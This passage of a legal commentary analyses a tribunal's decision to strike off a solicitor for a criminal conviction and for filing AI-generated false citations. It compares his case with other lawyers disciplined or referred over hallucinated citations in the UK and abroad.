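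So the tribunal had to make the judgment itself, and it explained little of that judgment in its findings. It at least said that it had applied the test in *Wingate* to the conviction, but it did not mention *Wingate* in its findings on the AI charge. The panel in *Adetoye* did better with similar admissions, briefly explaining why signing each document showed a lack of integrity.

A reader can assemble most of the missing reasoning from other parts of the judgment. The tribunal quotes the duty to check from *Ayinde* and holds that Kumar, as a regulated person, had to meet his profession's standards. In the part on sanction, it finds that he started using AI "without giving any proper thought to the consequences", which is close to Sharp's description of the solicitor who neither thought nor cared. Together with the repetition, this makes a solid case under Principle 5. The case would have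 been more convincing if the tribunal had set it out before making the finding, since it should decide whether a lawyer lacked integrity before it considers the sanction.

The tribunal's reasoning on paragraph 1.4 is harder to reconstruct. Kumar had admitted sending false material but denied consciously trying to mislead, so the finding depended on whether the rule requires a conscious attempt. The tribunal could have settled that in a sentence, as it did for paragraph 2.4. There it explained what was wrong with his use of *Day* and *Baxendale-Walker*, and it did not need his admissions to reach a conclusion.

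## How the tribunal arrived at striking off

After finding both charges proved, the tribunal had to choose a sanction, and its rules required it to consider its own guidance. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Guidance Note on Sanction* (2025), then in its 11th edition, takes its method from *Fuglers v SRA*, a 2014 High Court case about a law firm that let Portsmouth's football club run more than £10 million through the firm's client account after the club's bank froze the club's account. Mr Justice Popplewell described three stages: the tribunal assesses how serious the misconduct was, considers the purpose of sanctions, and then chooses the sanction that best serves that purpose given that seriousness.

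Seriousness depends mainly on how far the lawyer was to blame (culpability) and on harm, including harm the lawyer intended or could reasonably have foreseen. Aggravating and mitigating factors then raise or lower the assessment. A panel that has used a factor to assess seriousness should not use it again as an aggravating factor. The panel considers personal mitigation, such as illness or family circumstances, only after reaching a provisional sanction. It should choose the least severe outcome that deals adequately with the misconduct.

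The panel let Hitchens, the SRA's barrister, address it on sanction because the case raised points of wider interest. He argued that striking off was the starting point for the conviction. For the AI charge, he said only that striking off was within the appropriate range.

### The conviction

The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal rated both culpability and harm as "very high" for the conviction. It found that Kumar had acted for financial gain, planned his actions and breached a position of trust. As an experienced immigration lawyer, he knew the arrangement was unlawful, and he controlled it throughout. The harm was the damage to public confidence and the exploitation of a vulnerable man through low, cash-in-hand wages. The tribunal treated Kumar's abuse of authority, the criminal offence and his habit of blaming outside causes as aggravating factors.

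Most of this follows from the sentencing judge's findings, but parts are open to criticism. The tribunal counted Kumar's blaming of others twice, towards culpability and as an aggravating factor. It also found that he "had misled the regulator when submitting formal communications", but did not say which ones. If it meant the email of 9 April, that finding belongs to the AI charge. Under the guidance, misleading the regulator increases culpability when the lawyer does it deliberately, and the SRA had not alleged that Kumar misled it deliberately.

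A solicitor who is convicted and given a community order is not always struck off. *Solicitors Regulation Authority v Main* (2018) concerned a solicitor convicted of sexual assault and racially aggravated assault at a rowing club's Christmas dinner. He received a community order with 200 hours of unpaid work, 50 more than Kumar. The tribunal suspended him for just over 11 months. On appeal, the SRA's barrister said striking off was the usual sanction after a conviction, but asked for a suspension of at least four years. The High Court agreed that Main's suspension should be significantly longer.

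Main's offences, however, were unrelated to his legal work and happened on one evening, whereas Kumar's lasted for months and broke the same law he advised clients on. The court in *Main* also found a table of sanctions from other conviction cases unhelpful, so a comparison with a single case shows little.

### The AI charge

On the AI charge, the tribunal accepted that mistakes happen and that not every mistake is a matter for the regulator. But it rated Kumar's culpability as "very high" because he had used AI without proper thought or checks, and had then repeated his errors after the SRA had explained them. The tribunal gave this repetition "very substantial weight".

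The tribunal needed to rely on Kumar's failure to heed a warning, because its other findings would fit almost anyone who files an unchecked AI citation. There is some precedent for treating such a failure so severely. In *In the matter of a solicitor (Jiwaji)*, decided in 2000, Lord Bingham upheld the striking off of a solicitor even though nobody had accused him of dishonesty and no client had lost money. The solicitor had undermined the Law Society's control over financial records after a series of failures that culminated in "the clearest possible warning". But that solicitor had a serious record, whereas Kumar had no earlier disciplinary findings, and his warning was a letter he answered the next day.

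The tribunal should have said how much credit Kumar deserved for admitting that he had used AI. The guidance lists early, frank admissions among the mitigating factors, and Kumar admitted it within a day of each of the SRA's questions, but the tribunal's assessment omits this. It could reasonably have given him little credit, since his first admission came in an email with new false citations and he was still defending his belief about AI in July.

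The tribunal rated the harm as "high", one step below its rating for the conviction. It described misleading a court, and by extension a tribunal, as a breach of a cardinal duty. It said Kumar had abandoned his responsibilities as a regulated lawyer and that this had "a potentially unlimited impact".

That phrase is hard to fit into the guidance, which asks what harm the lawyer caused, intended or could reasonably have foreseen. The actual harm was small. The SRA's barrister had to spend time checking the citations, but nobody based a decision on them. The foreseeable harm was greater, because a panel that trusted Kumar's account of the law might have been more lenient than the authorities allowed.

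Although Hitchens was prosecuting for the SRA, he offered as a mitigating feature that Kumar was representing himself and so had no client whose case he could damage. The tribunal accepted that this reduced the actual harm but refused to treat it as mitigation, because Kumar "was seeking to be the direct beneficiary of his own misconduct".

The High Court's decision in *Solicitors Regulation Authority v Sharma* (2010) gives this view some support. Sharma had forged eight signatures on documents for a share deal involving his own company. The tribunal suspended him for three years, partly because it saw no harm to the public and because he owned all the company's shares. Mr Justice Coulson rejected both reasons and said it was "wholly erroneous" to treat dishonesty in a solicitor's own affairs as a much lesser offence.

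But Sharma was dishonest, and the argument about benefit applies too widely. Anyone who defends himself hopes to benefit from what he files, and so does a lawyer who files false citations to win a client's case. The tribunal could have answered more simply that it had already given Kumar credit for the absence of a client when it assessed harm, and that treating the same fact as mitigation would have counted it twice.

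### Kumar's mitigation

Kumar relied heavily on his personal circumstances. In his Answer he said he had been serving his community order, receiving intensive mental health treatment and coping with the death of his mother-in-law. In his reply to the AI charge he added that he had suffered from depression and anxiety since 2020 and was in severe financial hardship. He was his family's main provider and had enrolled on a course to become a solicitor. He also argued he had a "right to be forgotten". At the hearing he pointed to his complaint-free record, called striking off unfair and unreasonable, and proposed a suspension.

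The tribunal noted Kumar's clean disciplinary record but did not accept that his remorse showed genuine insight. Most of his other mitigation was limited in weight by *Bolton v The Law Society*, the 1994 Court of Appeal decision on which the guidance relies most. Sir Thomas Bingham, then Master of the Rolls, explained that disciplinary orders mainly protect the profession's reputation, so personal mitigation carries less weight than in a criminal court. He accepted that striking off could be close to tragic for a solicitor's family, but held that the profession's reputation mattered more than "the fortunes of any individual member".

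In 2006, the High Court applied *Bolton* to criminal conduct. According to *Law Society v Claire Louise Wilson* (2006), a case note from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, the tribunal in that case had wrongly given considerable weight to personal mitigation. It should have asked whether the crime required striking off to protect the profession's reputation. Kumar's family and financial difficulties were therefore unlikely to save him from being struck off for his conviction.

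Under the guidance, illness may reduce a sanction if it affected the lawyer's ability to meet the standards of a reasonable solicitor and a suitably qualified practitioner supports that with medical evidence. Kumar produced fit notes, which certify that a person is not fit for work. The only certified period the judgment specifies ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026, starting more than seven weeks after the email of 9 April. Even a note covering the time of the email would not have shown how his illness affected his ability to check a citation or decide not to use one.

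The tribunal found Kumar's medical notes insufficient, but it applied too strict a test to them on the AI charge. It said they did not show that his mental capacities were so impaired that he was "exonerated from complying with his duties". Mitigation can reduce blame without removing the duty. When considering his conviction, the tribunal had applied a better test, whether the medical evidence provided genuine mitigation, and found that it did not. It would probably have reached the same conclusion on the AI charge, since it mentions no stronger evidence there.

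The SRA accepted that Kumar could not pay costs and did not ask for any, so the tribunal made no costs order.

### From the lowest sanction upwards

Before choosing a sanction, the tribunal considered what sanctions are for. It relied on *Bolton* for the need to maintain the profession's reputation. It said Kumar had badly damaged that reputation because the public trusts solicitors to respect the law and not to be convicted of crimes. Under *Bolton*, a disciplinary order is also not primarily meant to punish, especially when the lawyer has already served a criminal sentence, which answers much of Kumar's complaint about double punishment.

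Kumar's community order had punished only the employment offence, however, and for the AI charge the tribunal turned to deterrence. Bingham had said that a penalty might sometimes punish a solicitor and deter others "tempted to behave in the same way". (The tribunal's quotation has "act" instead of "behave", a harmless slip but an awkward one in this judgment.)

The tribunal then considered the available sanctions "from the bottom up". These sanctions apply to registered foreign lawyers as well as solicitors, and the guidance arranges them roughly as follows.

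| Sanction | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| No order | Seriousness or culpability is low, and any sanction would be unfair or disproportionate |
| Reprimand | The misconduct justifies only the lowest sanction; culpability and the risk of repetition are typically low |
| Fine | A reprimand is too little, but neither public protection nor the profession's reputation justifies suspension; the bands run from £0–£5,000 to over £70,000, with no upper limit |
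| Restriction order | The public needs protection through conditions on practice, such as a ban on holding client money; the tribunal can combine this with any other sanction |
| Suspended suspension | The misconduct merits suspension, but restrictions on practice can control the risk |
| Fixed-term suspension | The lawyer should leave practice at once, but not permanently |
| Indefinite suspension | The misconduct merits striking off, but exceptional personal mitigation makes that unjust, or the lawyer has a realistic prospect of recovering or responding to retraining |
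| Striking off | Seriousness is at the highest level, and protecting the public or the profession's reputation requires it |

The judgment gives the result of this exercise but not the steps. Once the tribunal had rated culpability as very high on both charges, a fine or anything less was plainly no longer an option. That left suspension or striking off, and the tribunal never directly explains why suspension would not have been enough.

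Some of the tribunal's findings support suspension as much as striking off. Under the guidance, a lack of insight that casts doubt on a lawyer's ability to practise properly is a reason to suspend. The tribunal should have at least briefly addressed indefinite suspension, which is available for lawyers who may recover from illness or respond to retraining, because Kumar was relying on illness and had enrolled on a course. He had weakened his position by arguing in writing that even an "indefinite restriction" would be disproportionate. The tribunal could have rejected indefinite suspension on the grounds that he had no convincing medical evidence and was a poor candidate for retraining because he still did not see what he had done wrong.

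### Either charge alone

The tribunal said in paragraph 28.16 that it would have imposed the same sanction for either charge alone. This is easy to accept for the conviction, because the SRA proposed striking off as the starting point and the findings about Kumar's knowledge, planning and exploitation of the client would support it even without the remark about misleading the regulator.

The statement is bolder when applied to the AI charge. Hitchens had said only that striking off was within the range, which leaves room for a suspension, but the tribunal said it would have chosen striking off.

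The tribunal was also describing a case that it had not heard. Its three members had just found that Kumar had exploited a client and deliberately broken immigration laws, which would have been hard to put aside. The judgment partly mixes the charges. Its paragraph on reputation moves from the public's dismay at a lawyer's criminal conviction to the need to deter AI misuse, and the tribunal worked through the list of sanctions only once, for Kumar's conduct as a whole.

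If the AI charge had been the only one, the tribunal would have seen a lawyer with no conviction, no disciplinary record and no client, whom nobody accused of dishonesty. He would have sent two documents with faulty citations, four weeks apart. The tribunal might still have struck him off for ignoring the SRA's warning, but it would have had to explain why a long suspension was not enough. It is hard to imagine the AI charge arising in this form without the conviction, because Kumar used the false citations to plead for leniency over it.

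The tribunal did assess culpability and harm separately for each charge. Its main reason for rating Kumar's culpability so highly on the AI charge was the repetition, which had nothing to do with the conviction. The guidance also allows a panel to decide on a sanction for each charge. The statement is therefore good evidence of what these three members thought Kumar's use of AI deserved. It would be stronger evidence if they had shown how they reached striking off on that charge without the conviction.

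### A test made for dishonesty

Finally, the tribunal held that Kumar's conduct required striking off "absent exceptional circumstances", a test that comes from the courts' treatment of dishonesty. It considered *Sharma* and *James* in particular, both cases about dishonest solicitors, and found no such circumstances.

Coulson set out the test in paragraph 13 of *Sharma*. Every factor he lists there concerns the dishonesty itself, such as whether it was momentary or benefited the solicitor. In *James*, Lord Justice Flaux added that the exceptional circumstances must relate in some way to the dishonesty. A panel cannot apply that test as written to a lawyer nobody has accused of dishonesty.

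Other lawyers have understood the test in the same way. Capsticks' *Regulatory Newsletter* (2018) summarised *James* as a decision about "a dishonest solicitor". It also misprinted the case number as 2058, as the tribunal did in Kumar's judgment. 2 Hare Court (2024), discussing a later appeal by a solicitor named Abbas, likewise said that a solicitor found to have been dishonest needs exceptional circumstances to avoid being struck off.

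The tribunal's guidance puts the exceptional circumstances test in its section on dishonesty. A separate passage covers cases without dishonesty and does not mention exceptional circumstances. Under that passage, striking off can be appropriate when the misconduct is very serious and the lawyer has departed very seriously from the required standards of integrity, probity and trustworthiness. The panel should consider the facts as a whole, especially how leaving the lawyer on the roll would affect public confidence.

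The difference matters because a dishonest solicitor will almost certainly be struck off unless he can persuade the tribunal otherwise. In *Bolton*, Bingham created no such presumption for cases without dishonesty. He said striking off might well follow a lapse of that kind, but not necessarily, and that choosing between it and suspension often involved "a fine and difficult exercise of judgment". Bolton had released clients' money to relatives in a property transaction without adequate security. The tribunal found him honest and suspended him. A lower court replaced the suspension with a fine, and the Court of Appeal restored the suspension.

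Borrowing the test especially hurt Kumar's argument about his health. Flaux was strict about stress and depression partly because the solicitors in *James* had known they were being dishonest despite their illness. That reasoning does not apply to someone accused of failing to check his work, because illness can make a person careless without his knowing that he is doing anything wrong.

Kingsley Napley's *Is it time to re-visit Bolton?* (2018) raises the wider question of whether the starting point for sanction should be lower when a solicitor was reckless. When Bingham warned of severe sanctions for solicitors who lacked "complete integrity", he seems to have had in mind something close to dishonesty. *Wingate* has since made it clear that a solicitor can lack integrity without deliberate wrongdoing. Using the dishonesty test for a reckless solicitor raises the starting point instead of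 lowering it.

Kumar's striking off can look odd beside cases that ended in suspension. Legal Futures' *Junior solicitor avoids strike-off after deleting part of handover note* describes a dishonest solicitor who tried to cover up that he had not done some work. The tribunal found exceptional circumstances and suspended him for two years. *Dishonesty* (Hughes-Williams, 2025) places Goodwin, another suspended solicitor, in a small group who persuaded the tribunal to be lenient with strong evidence of health problems, stress or an isolated lapse. Kumar lacked such evidence, but he had not been found dishonest.

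There is a reasonable case for the tribunal's approach. The tribunal assessed the seriousness of Kumar's conduct without presuming that he should be struck off, and decided that striking off was necessary. It only then looked for exceptional circumstances that could spare him, which on this reading gave him one more chance. The guidance on indefinite suspension works similarly, since it allows "truly compelling and exceptional personal mitigation" to spare a lawyer whose misconduct would otherwise merit striking off, whether or not it was dishonest.

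The courts have also been strict about illness as mitigation in cases of serious crime without dishonesty. In *Farrimond*, a solicitor pleaded guilty to the attempted murder of his wife, and psychiatric evidence substantially reduced his criminal sentence. The tribunal suspended him indefinitely, but the High Court allowed the SRA's appeal to have him struck off. Flaux drew on that decision in *James*. The reasoning in *Bolton* about reputation applies here too, because the public may lose confidence in a profession that keeps a reckless lawyer, even if he is honest.

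These arguments work well for the conviction, where the tribunal would almost certainly have reached the same result without *Sharma* or *James*. They are weaker for the AI charge, because *Farrimond* concerned attempted murder and the wording on indefinite suspension helps only after a panel has explained why the misconduct merits striking off. The tribunal would have done better to use the guidance on cases without dishonesty, which would have directed it to consider how the public would view Kumar staying on the register. It might still have struck him off for repeating his errors after a warning, but it would have had to weigh striking off against suspension, as Bingham's judgment requires.

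## What happened to other lawyers who filed false citations

Kumar appears to be the only lawyer whom a UK tribunal has struck off over AI-generated citations. His case is less unusual than it sounds, because hardly any similar cases have reached a final decision. English judges have criticised many lawyers for filing false citations and referred them to a regulator, and the referral is usually the last public news of them.

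### How many cases there are

The SRA is investigating some of the 42 reports of possible AI misuse that it received between July 2025 and July 2026. The issues include inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality, according to the Law Society Gazette. The SRA said in its August 2026 warning notice that some reports came from senior judges and others from solicitors who reported themselves. The reports are only allegations, and some do not involve invented cases.

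The number is tiny compared with all the reports the SRA receives. New Law Journal's *Misconduct reports soar at SRA* (2026) says the regulator reviewed almost 9,000 reports of possible misconduct in the six months to the end of April. If that rate held for a year, about one report in 400 would concern AI.

The best public count of incidents is a list of UK cases involving false citations kept by Matthew Lee, a barrister. The list had 76 entries in early September, when he added Kumar's case (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*), and 100 by 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Lee knew of two or three cases when he first wrote about the subject in February 2025, and had expected better technology to make the problem fade by now.

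Unlike the SRA's figure, Lee's list covers the whole UK and everyone who files documents, including people without lawyers. It includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones, and Lee warns that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI or behaved improperly. He counts research entries, which are not always separate judgments. The rise from 76 to 100 in eight weeks partly reflects how fast he finds and writes up decisions.

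Of the 100 entries, 18 fall in the category for lawyers and law-firm teams, 64 concern people or companies without a lawyer, and 18 are mixed or unclear. Lawyers who represent themselves go into the group of 64, so Kumar should be there.

Lee's list suggests that at the end of October no other lawyer in England had been through a full disciplinary hearing over AI citations, though he may have missed a case. His breakdown by court shows 24 entries from employment tribunals, 21 from the First-tier Tribunal, 17 from the High Court and 16 from the Upper Tribunal. Kumar's is the only entry from the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, and there are none from the Bar's disciplinary tribunal, which hears serious charges against barristers.

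### From the judge to the regulator

Usually the judge or the opposing lawyers find that a case does not exist or does not support the argument. The judge then orders the lawyers responsible to explain in witness statements what happened, and often to attend a hearing. Their explanations could lead to proceedings for contempt of court, so the judge may remind them that they can take legal advice and need not incriminate themselves.

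At the hearing, the judge asks first whether a contempt may have been committed and then whether it is worth pursuing. Lawyers have mostly avoided contempt at one stage or the other, because it requires more than carelessness. The judge also decides what other action to take, using factors in *Ayinde* that include the origin of the false material, the lawyer's candour, the need to enforce standards, what the lawyer did to limit the damage, and the burden on everyone else. A rebuke alone is rarely enough, so the usual result is a referral.

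A referral to the SRA does not establish misconduct. In one of the cases described below, the judge stressed that he was making no final findings of fact and left the SRA to decide whether the solicitors had broken its rules and what sanction would be right. The SRA can close such a case, deal with it internally or prosecute it before the tribunal. Since *Dentons*, it also has to show that the failing was serious enough to count as misconduct. Some referrals will probably end without a finding against the lawyer.

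Disciplinary cases can take a long time. The High Court referred the lawyers in *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* to their regulators in June 2025, and eighteen months later neither regulator appears to have published a decision on any of them. The SRA has a growing backlog. It was sending 220 cases a month for investigation in the six months to April 2026, up from 156 two years earlier. Jonathan Peddie, its head of investigations, told the New Law Journal that he had moved staff and money from other work to cope, and that this could not last.

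Kumar's case skipped most of this because the SRA was already prosecuting him, and the tribunal heard the AI charge sixteen weeks after the errors came to light. He was therefore sanctioned long before lawyers whose false citations came to light a year earlier. Being sanctioned first does not show that he behaved worse than they did.

### Real cases, wrongly cited

The English case most like Kumar's is *Sabrena Rodney v Gee’z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (Judge Grimshaw, 2026), which began as a small claim about the return of some goods. A firm called AML Legal had filed three documents in support of a client's appeal. As far as the judge could tell, all the cases in them existed. But the firm had cited a case called *C v C* with a number that belongs to a judgment about disclosure in family proceedings, and had used it for two points of law, neither of which it supported. The firm had also given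 *Grace v Black Horse*, a consumer credit case, the number of an immigration case with a claimant of the same name. Two other cases it cited were irrelevant.

These are much the same faults as in Kumar's Answer, and the documents contained other signs of AI. A list of authorities meant for the court included the remark "Your case contained disputed facts about re-entry". Another note began "Relevance: your client was a litigant in person". Both read like unedited advice to a lawyer. The grounds of appeal also had an unfilled placeholder for a page number.

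The solicitor who ran the case had qualified in 1995 and had never been before a regulator. He said a paralegal had used the research tools in the firm's case-management software, and that he had reviewed the results without verifying the citations. The firm's director, whose name appeared at the end of one document, said she had not written or supervised it and that the software had inserted her name. Grimshaw found that explanation hard to accept because her name was where an author would sign.

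When the other side's barrister pointed out the errors, a new barrister replaced the main written argument and acknowledged at the start of the new version that the original contained inaccurate citations. Kumar needed to do the same on 9 April. The correction was incomplete because the other two faulty documents stayed in the appeal papers. Both solicitors later apologised, and each took a short Open University course on generative AI four days before the hearing on 23 April 2026.

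Grimshaw accepted that the first solicitor was genuinely remorseful. He attributed the errors to "a reckless disregard for ensuring accuracy" rather than any attempt to deceive. He decided that contempt proceedings would be disproportionate, partly because the cases seemed to exist, the errors had little effect on the litigation beyond taking up court time, and the firm had acted once it knew about them. The solicitor asked him not to involve the SRA, saying that everyone had learned from the episode. Grimshaw referred both solicitors anyway and ordered that his judgment be published.

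The facts were similar, and so were the descriptions of the lawyers' states of mind, but Kumar was struck off, while two other lawyers have so far received a public rebuke and a referral. There are good reasons to treat Kumar more severely, above all the second false document. But AML Legal's errors were in some ways worse, because the firm had a client whose appeal was at stake, a solicitor had signed a statement of truth on one of the documents, and two lawyers could have checked the work.

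### A second misleading letter

Kumar's repeated errors have a close parallel at Pinsent Masons, a large commercial law firm. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Judge Mullen (2026) was considering a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else. The draft order would also have released the practitioner from liability as a liquidator, and on 20 March 2026 Mullen asked what power the court had to do that.

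A junior solicitor, whom the judgment calls "Lawyer A", put the question to an AI system that the firm was testing. It first suggested a rule about the inspection of court files. When Lawyer A asked about rule 12.37 of the insolvency rules, the system cited an express power of release in paragraph 5 and, on request, supplied the full wording. That wording does not exist, and the real paragraph concerns who may apply when one of the outgoing office-holders is a company's administrator.

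The system's output included several warnings to check the text on the government's legislation website. Lawyer A did not check it, and sent the wording to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once searched for such a power herself and found nothing, but assumed that her colleague had done better. The partner in charge approved the draft letter without checking the rule, and because he had approved it, the senior associate gave it only a quick look. Later that afternoon Lawyer A asked the system again for the exact wording. It advised removing the quotation marks and paraphrasing the passage if nobody could verify it. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks but left the words unchanged, and the letter sent to the court introduced them with "provides as follows".

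Mullen looked up the rule, found nothing of the kind in it, and asked for an explanation. In a letter dated 14 April, the firm replied that the passage was a "summary conclusion" drawn from several provisions and was never meant as a quotation. Lawyer A had used AI to help write this letter too. Mullen could not accept the explanation and ordered the lawyers to give evidence.

Pinsent Masons then disclosed 59 pages of Lawyer A's exchanges with the system, reported itself to the SRA and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. Mullen was satisfied that the senior associate and the partner had not meant to mislead him. He found Lawyer A's conduct "very troubling". He said parts of the record could be read as an attempt to build a cover story, but were also consistent with a serious lack of care. He had no statement from Lawyer A, decided against further contempt proceedings and did not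 name the lawyer. He asked the SRA to explore whether Lawyer A had honestly believed what the two letters said.

Pinsent Masons' second letter came five days after Kumar's email of 9 April. In each case, someone had pointed out that a legal source did not say what the writer claimed, and a lawyer had used AI again to prepare the answer. Kumar was more open in one respect, since he admitted at once that he had used AI, whereas the court learned of the firm's use only after the judge ordered witness statements. But Kumar's opponent had asked him directly whether he had used it, and the senior associate responsible for the firm's reply did not know that AI had been used.

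Mullen also said that if the firm's first reply had given the true reason for the false text and apologised properly, he might have taken no action beyond making sure that the firm bore its clients' costs for the letter. That is a striking concession after *Ayinde*, and it suggests that much can depend on the first reply. The invented rule was a worse error than most of Kumar's, because it purported to grant an express legal power that did not exist, and the application had no opponent to catch it.

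### Immigration lawyers and barristers

Many of the other English referrals come from immigration law, which was Kumar's field. Lindsley, Keith and Blundell (2026) dealt with two solicitors together in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, where "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant. They heard the cases in October and November 2025, and the decision became public in February 2026. EIN's *Upper Tribunal issues further stern warning for immigration practitioners on AI misuse* highlights the decision's emphasis on checking authorities fully and supervising other people's work.

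The SRA is to investigate two solicitors, Tahir Mohammed and Zubair Rasheed. Mohammed had drafted an application for permission to appeal that cited non-existent or irrelevant cases. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (2026), he reported himself to the SRA. He also admitted putting emails that explained Home Office decisions into ChatGPT to "improve" them. The judges said that entering client letters and Home Office decisions into such a tool places the information in the public domain, and the SRA later quoted this passage in its warning notice. Mohammed therefore faces questions about confidentiality as well as citations. Rasheed had signed a claim form that contained false citations.

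Barristers have a separate regulator, the Bar Standards Board (BSB). In 2025 the Upper Tribunal referred Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman to it over one invented case in grounds of appeal he had drafted with ChatGPT. Legal Futures' *Barrister referred to BSB for misleading tribunal with ChatGPT* reports that he failed to admit what had happened and that the judges found he had "attempted to mislead the tribunal". However, they ruled out contempt proceedings and a referral to the police because he had not acted deliberately. These findings are consistent if the attempt to mislead was his conduct after the error came to light.

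Another barrister, Chowdhury Rahman, cited "entirely fictitious" and "wholly irrelevant" cases while representing two Honduran sisters seeking asylum. In October 2025, the judge was considering referring him to the Bar Standards Board, according to *Barrister risks disciplinary action over citing ‘entirely fictitious’ AI-generated cases* (Robbie, 2025).

Layla Parsons, the non-practising barrister who cited four invented cases, reported herself to the BSB. But the SRA, describing what is evidently her case, says the court was concerned that she had minimised the seriousness of misleading it.

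### Final outcomes abroad

The other finished disciplinary cases are all from abroad. The fullest recent example is from Ontario, where the Law Society Tribunal suspended Jisuh Lee for six months in July 2026. Mach (2026), in *‘Out of character’*, says this may be the first time a Canadian lawyer has lost a licence, even temporarily, partly because of AI-generated citations.

Jisuh Lee used ChatGPT to write a factum, the written argument for a court, in a family law case. The judge could not find several of the cases it cited. She first told him she had not used ChatGPT, then wrote to say that her staff had used it without her knowledge. She told the Law Society of Ontario, her regulator, the same story and refused to name the employee. In fact, she had written the factum herself. She had employed no associate since 2020 and no law student since the previous summer.

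The tribunal called her reliance on the invented cases reckless, but it was "extremely troubled" by the lies that followed. It also counted in her favour that she had a clean record over 30 years, knew little about ChatGPT, had repeatedly admitted her misconduct and had been working for free for a client with very little money. She must pay the Law Society of Ontario $10,000 and still faces contempt proceedings.

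Jisuh Lee lied to a court and to her regulator and kept her licence, while Kumar was struck off even though the SRA never accused him of dishonesty. The contrast is awkward for the English tribunal, but it may be due more to differences between the two systems than between the two lawyers. As *James* shows, an English solicitor who told Lee's lies would almost certainly have been struck off unless there were exceptional circumstances. In Ontario, Lee and the regulator had agreed on six months and asked the tribunal to approve it, so the tribunal was not choosing from the whole range of penalties. It was also convinced by Lee's remorse, whereas the tribunal in Kumar's case was not convinced by his.

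A similar case arose in Colorado in May 2023, when a lawyer named Zachariah Crabill filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He realised before the hearing that they were false but did not tell the judge, and when the judge raised the problem he blamed an intern. He later admitted what he had done. In November 2023 Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day, but required him to serve only 90 days if he completed two years of probation. ChatGPT was less than six months old when Crabill used it, and many lawyers had never heard of hallucinations. Kumar filed his Answer almost three years later, nine months after *Ayinde*.

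The European Court of Human Rights went further than either, barring a Romanian lawyer from appearing before it for two years. According to Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*, the court found that she had repeatedly made errors in submissions prepared with AI, citing cases that did not exist and inventing paragraphs in real judgments. The invented paragraphs resemble Kumar's false quotations from *James*. The exclusion is long, but it applies only to that court. The Romanian bar decides whether she may practise in Romania.

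American judges often impose fines or costs instead of referring lawyers for discipline. In *Lewis v Eagle County*, a federal court in Colorado dealt with a lawyer who had cited four invented cases, misrepresented four real ones and relied on a repealed law. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a worldwide database of such decisions, records a fine of $3,000 and a later order for $25,000 in costs. The day before the *Lewis* decision, another federal court warned a man who was representing himself about two invented cases and two false quotations.

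A lawyer's false citations can lose the client's case. Doughty Street Chambers' *38 UK cases involving hallucinations* describes *Flycatcher v Affable Avenue*, in which an American court responded to submissions with false citations by imposing "terminal sanctions", which end the case against the offending side regardless of the merits.

### What goes with a heavier outcome

| Lawyer or case | What was wrong | Response when challenged | Result so far |
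|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Four real cases with wrong references or holdings | Admitted using AI, but sent new false material | Struck off; appeal pending |
| *Ayinde* | Five invented cases | Called them "cosmetic errors" | Costs order; barrister and solicitor referred |
| *Al-Haroun* | 18 invented cases, others misused | Admitted relying on the client's research | Solicitor and firm referred |
| *UK and Munir* | Invented or irrelevant cases | One solicitor reported himself | SRA to investigate both solicitors |
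| *Rodney* | Real cases, wrongly cited or irrelevant | Replaced the main document and apologised | Both solicitors referred |
| *Cork v Smith* | Invented text of a rule | Sent a second misleading letter, then disclosed everything | Firm reported itself; SRA to investigate |
| Muhammad Rahman | One invented case | Did not admit it | Referred to the BSB |
| Jisuh Lee, Ontario | Invented cases | Lied to the court and regulator, then confessed | Six-month suspension; contempt case pending |
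| Crabill, Colorado | Invented cases | Blamed an intern, then confessed | Suspended, with 90 days to serve |
| Romanian lawyer, Strasbourg | Invented cases and paragraphs | – | Barred for two years |
| *Lewis*, Colorado | Four invented cases, four misrepresented | – | $28,000 in fine and costs |

The lawyers who lost the right to practise, even for a time, had come before a disciplinary body, whose job is to decide that question. The English judges in the other cases left that decision to the regulators. This is the clearest pattern in the cases, and it has little to do with what the lawyers did. Comparing Kumar with the solicitors in *Rodney* or *Cork v Smith* therefore means comparing a finished case with unfinished ones, and the SRA might still prosecute some of those solicitors.

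The number of false citations explains little of the difference in outcomes. Kumar was struck off although none of his four cases was invented, while the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* has so far only been referred over 18 invented cases. Muhammad Rahman was referred over one, as one would expect from *Ayinde*. Regulators may give the number more weight when choosing a sanction, but too few cases have finished to test that.

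Candour seems to matter much more. The lawyers before both North American tribunals had blamed someone else, and Mullen thought that an honest first letter might have ended the matter. Kumar compares fairly well, since he admitted using AI the day after the SRA asked and never blamed an intern or an employee. He received no credit for this, which is the part of his treatment that fits worst with the other cases.

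Kumar repeated the mistake after a warning, which counts heavily against him. The only clear English parallel is *Cork v Smith*, where the second document also turned an embarrassing mistake into something the judge thought the SRA had to investigate. But the Pinsent Masons lawyers in that case eventually gave accounts that Mullen accepted as frank, whereas Kumar was still defending one of his miscited cases on 13 April and his belief about AI in July.

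Kumar is also the only lawyer in the table who was being disciplined for a crime at the same time. His tribunal said it would have struck him off for the AI charge alone, but the longest exclusion in the completed cases abroad was two years, and the two suspended North Americans had lied. Three cases from three legal systems are a weak basis for calling the English tribunal wrong, especially when one of the penalties was agreed and another dates from 2023. They do show that other disciplinary bodies have thought suspension enough for conduct that was in some respects worse.

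The SRA's investigation of Pinsent Masons may offer a better comparison. It involves the same Code, the same month and a similar second mistake, but no criminal conviction. If the SRA prosecutes without alleging dishonesty, a panel will have to decide whether using AI carelessly twice is enough to end a solicitor's career.

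## The appeal to the High Court

Kumar has appealed to the Administrative Court, the part of the High Court that decided *James* and *Day*. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal still listed the appeal as pending in late November 2026, and he stays off the register in the meantime. No hearing date, grounds of appeal or ruling appears to be public yet, so it is unclear which parts of the decision he is challenging.

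### How the appeal works

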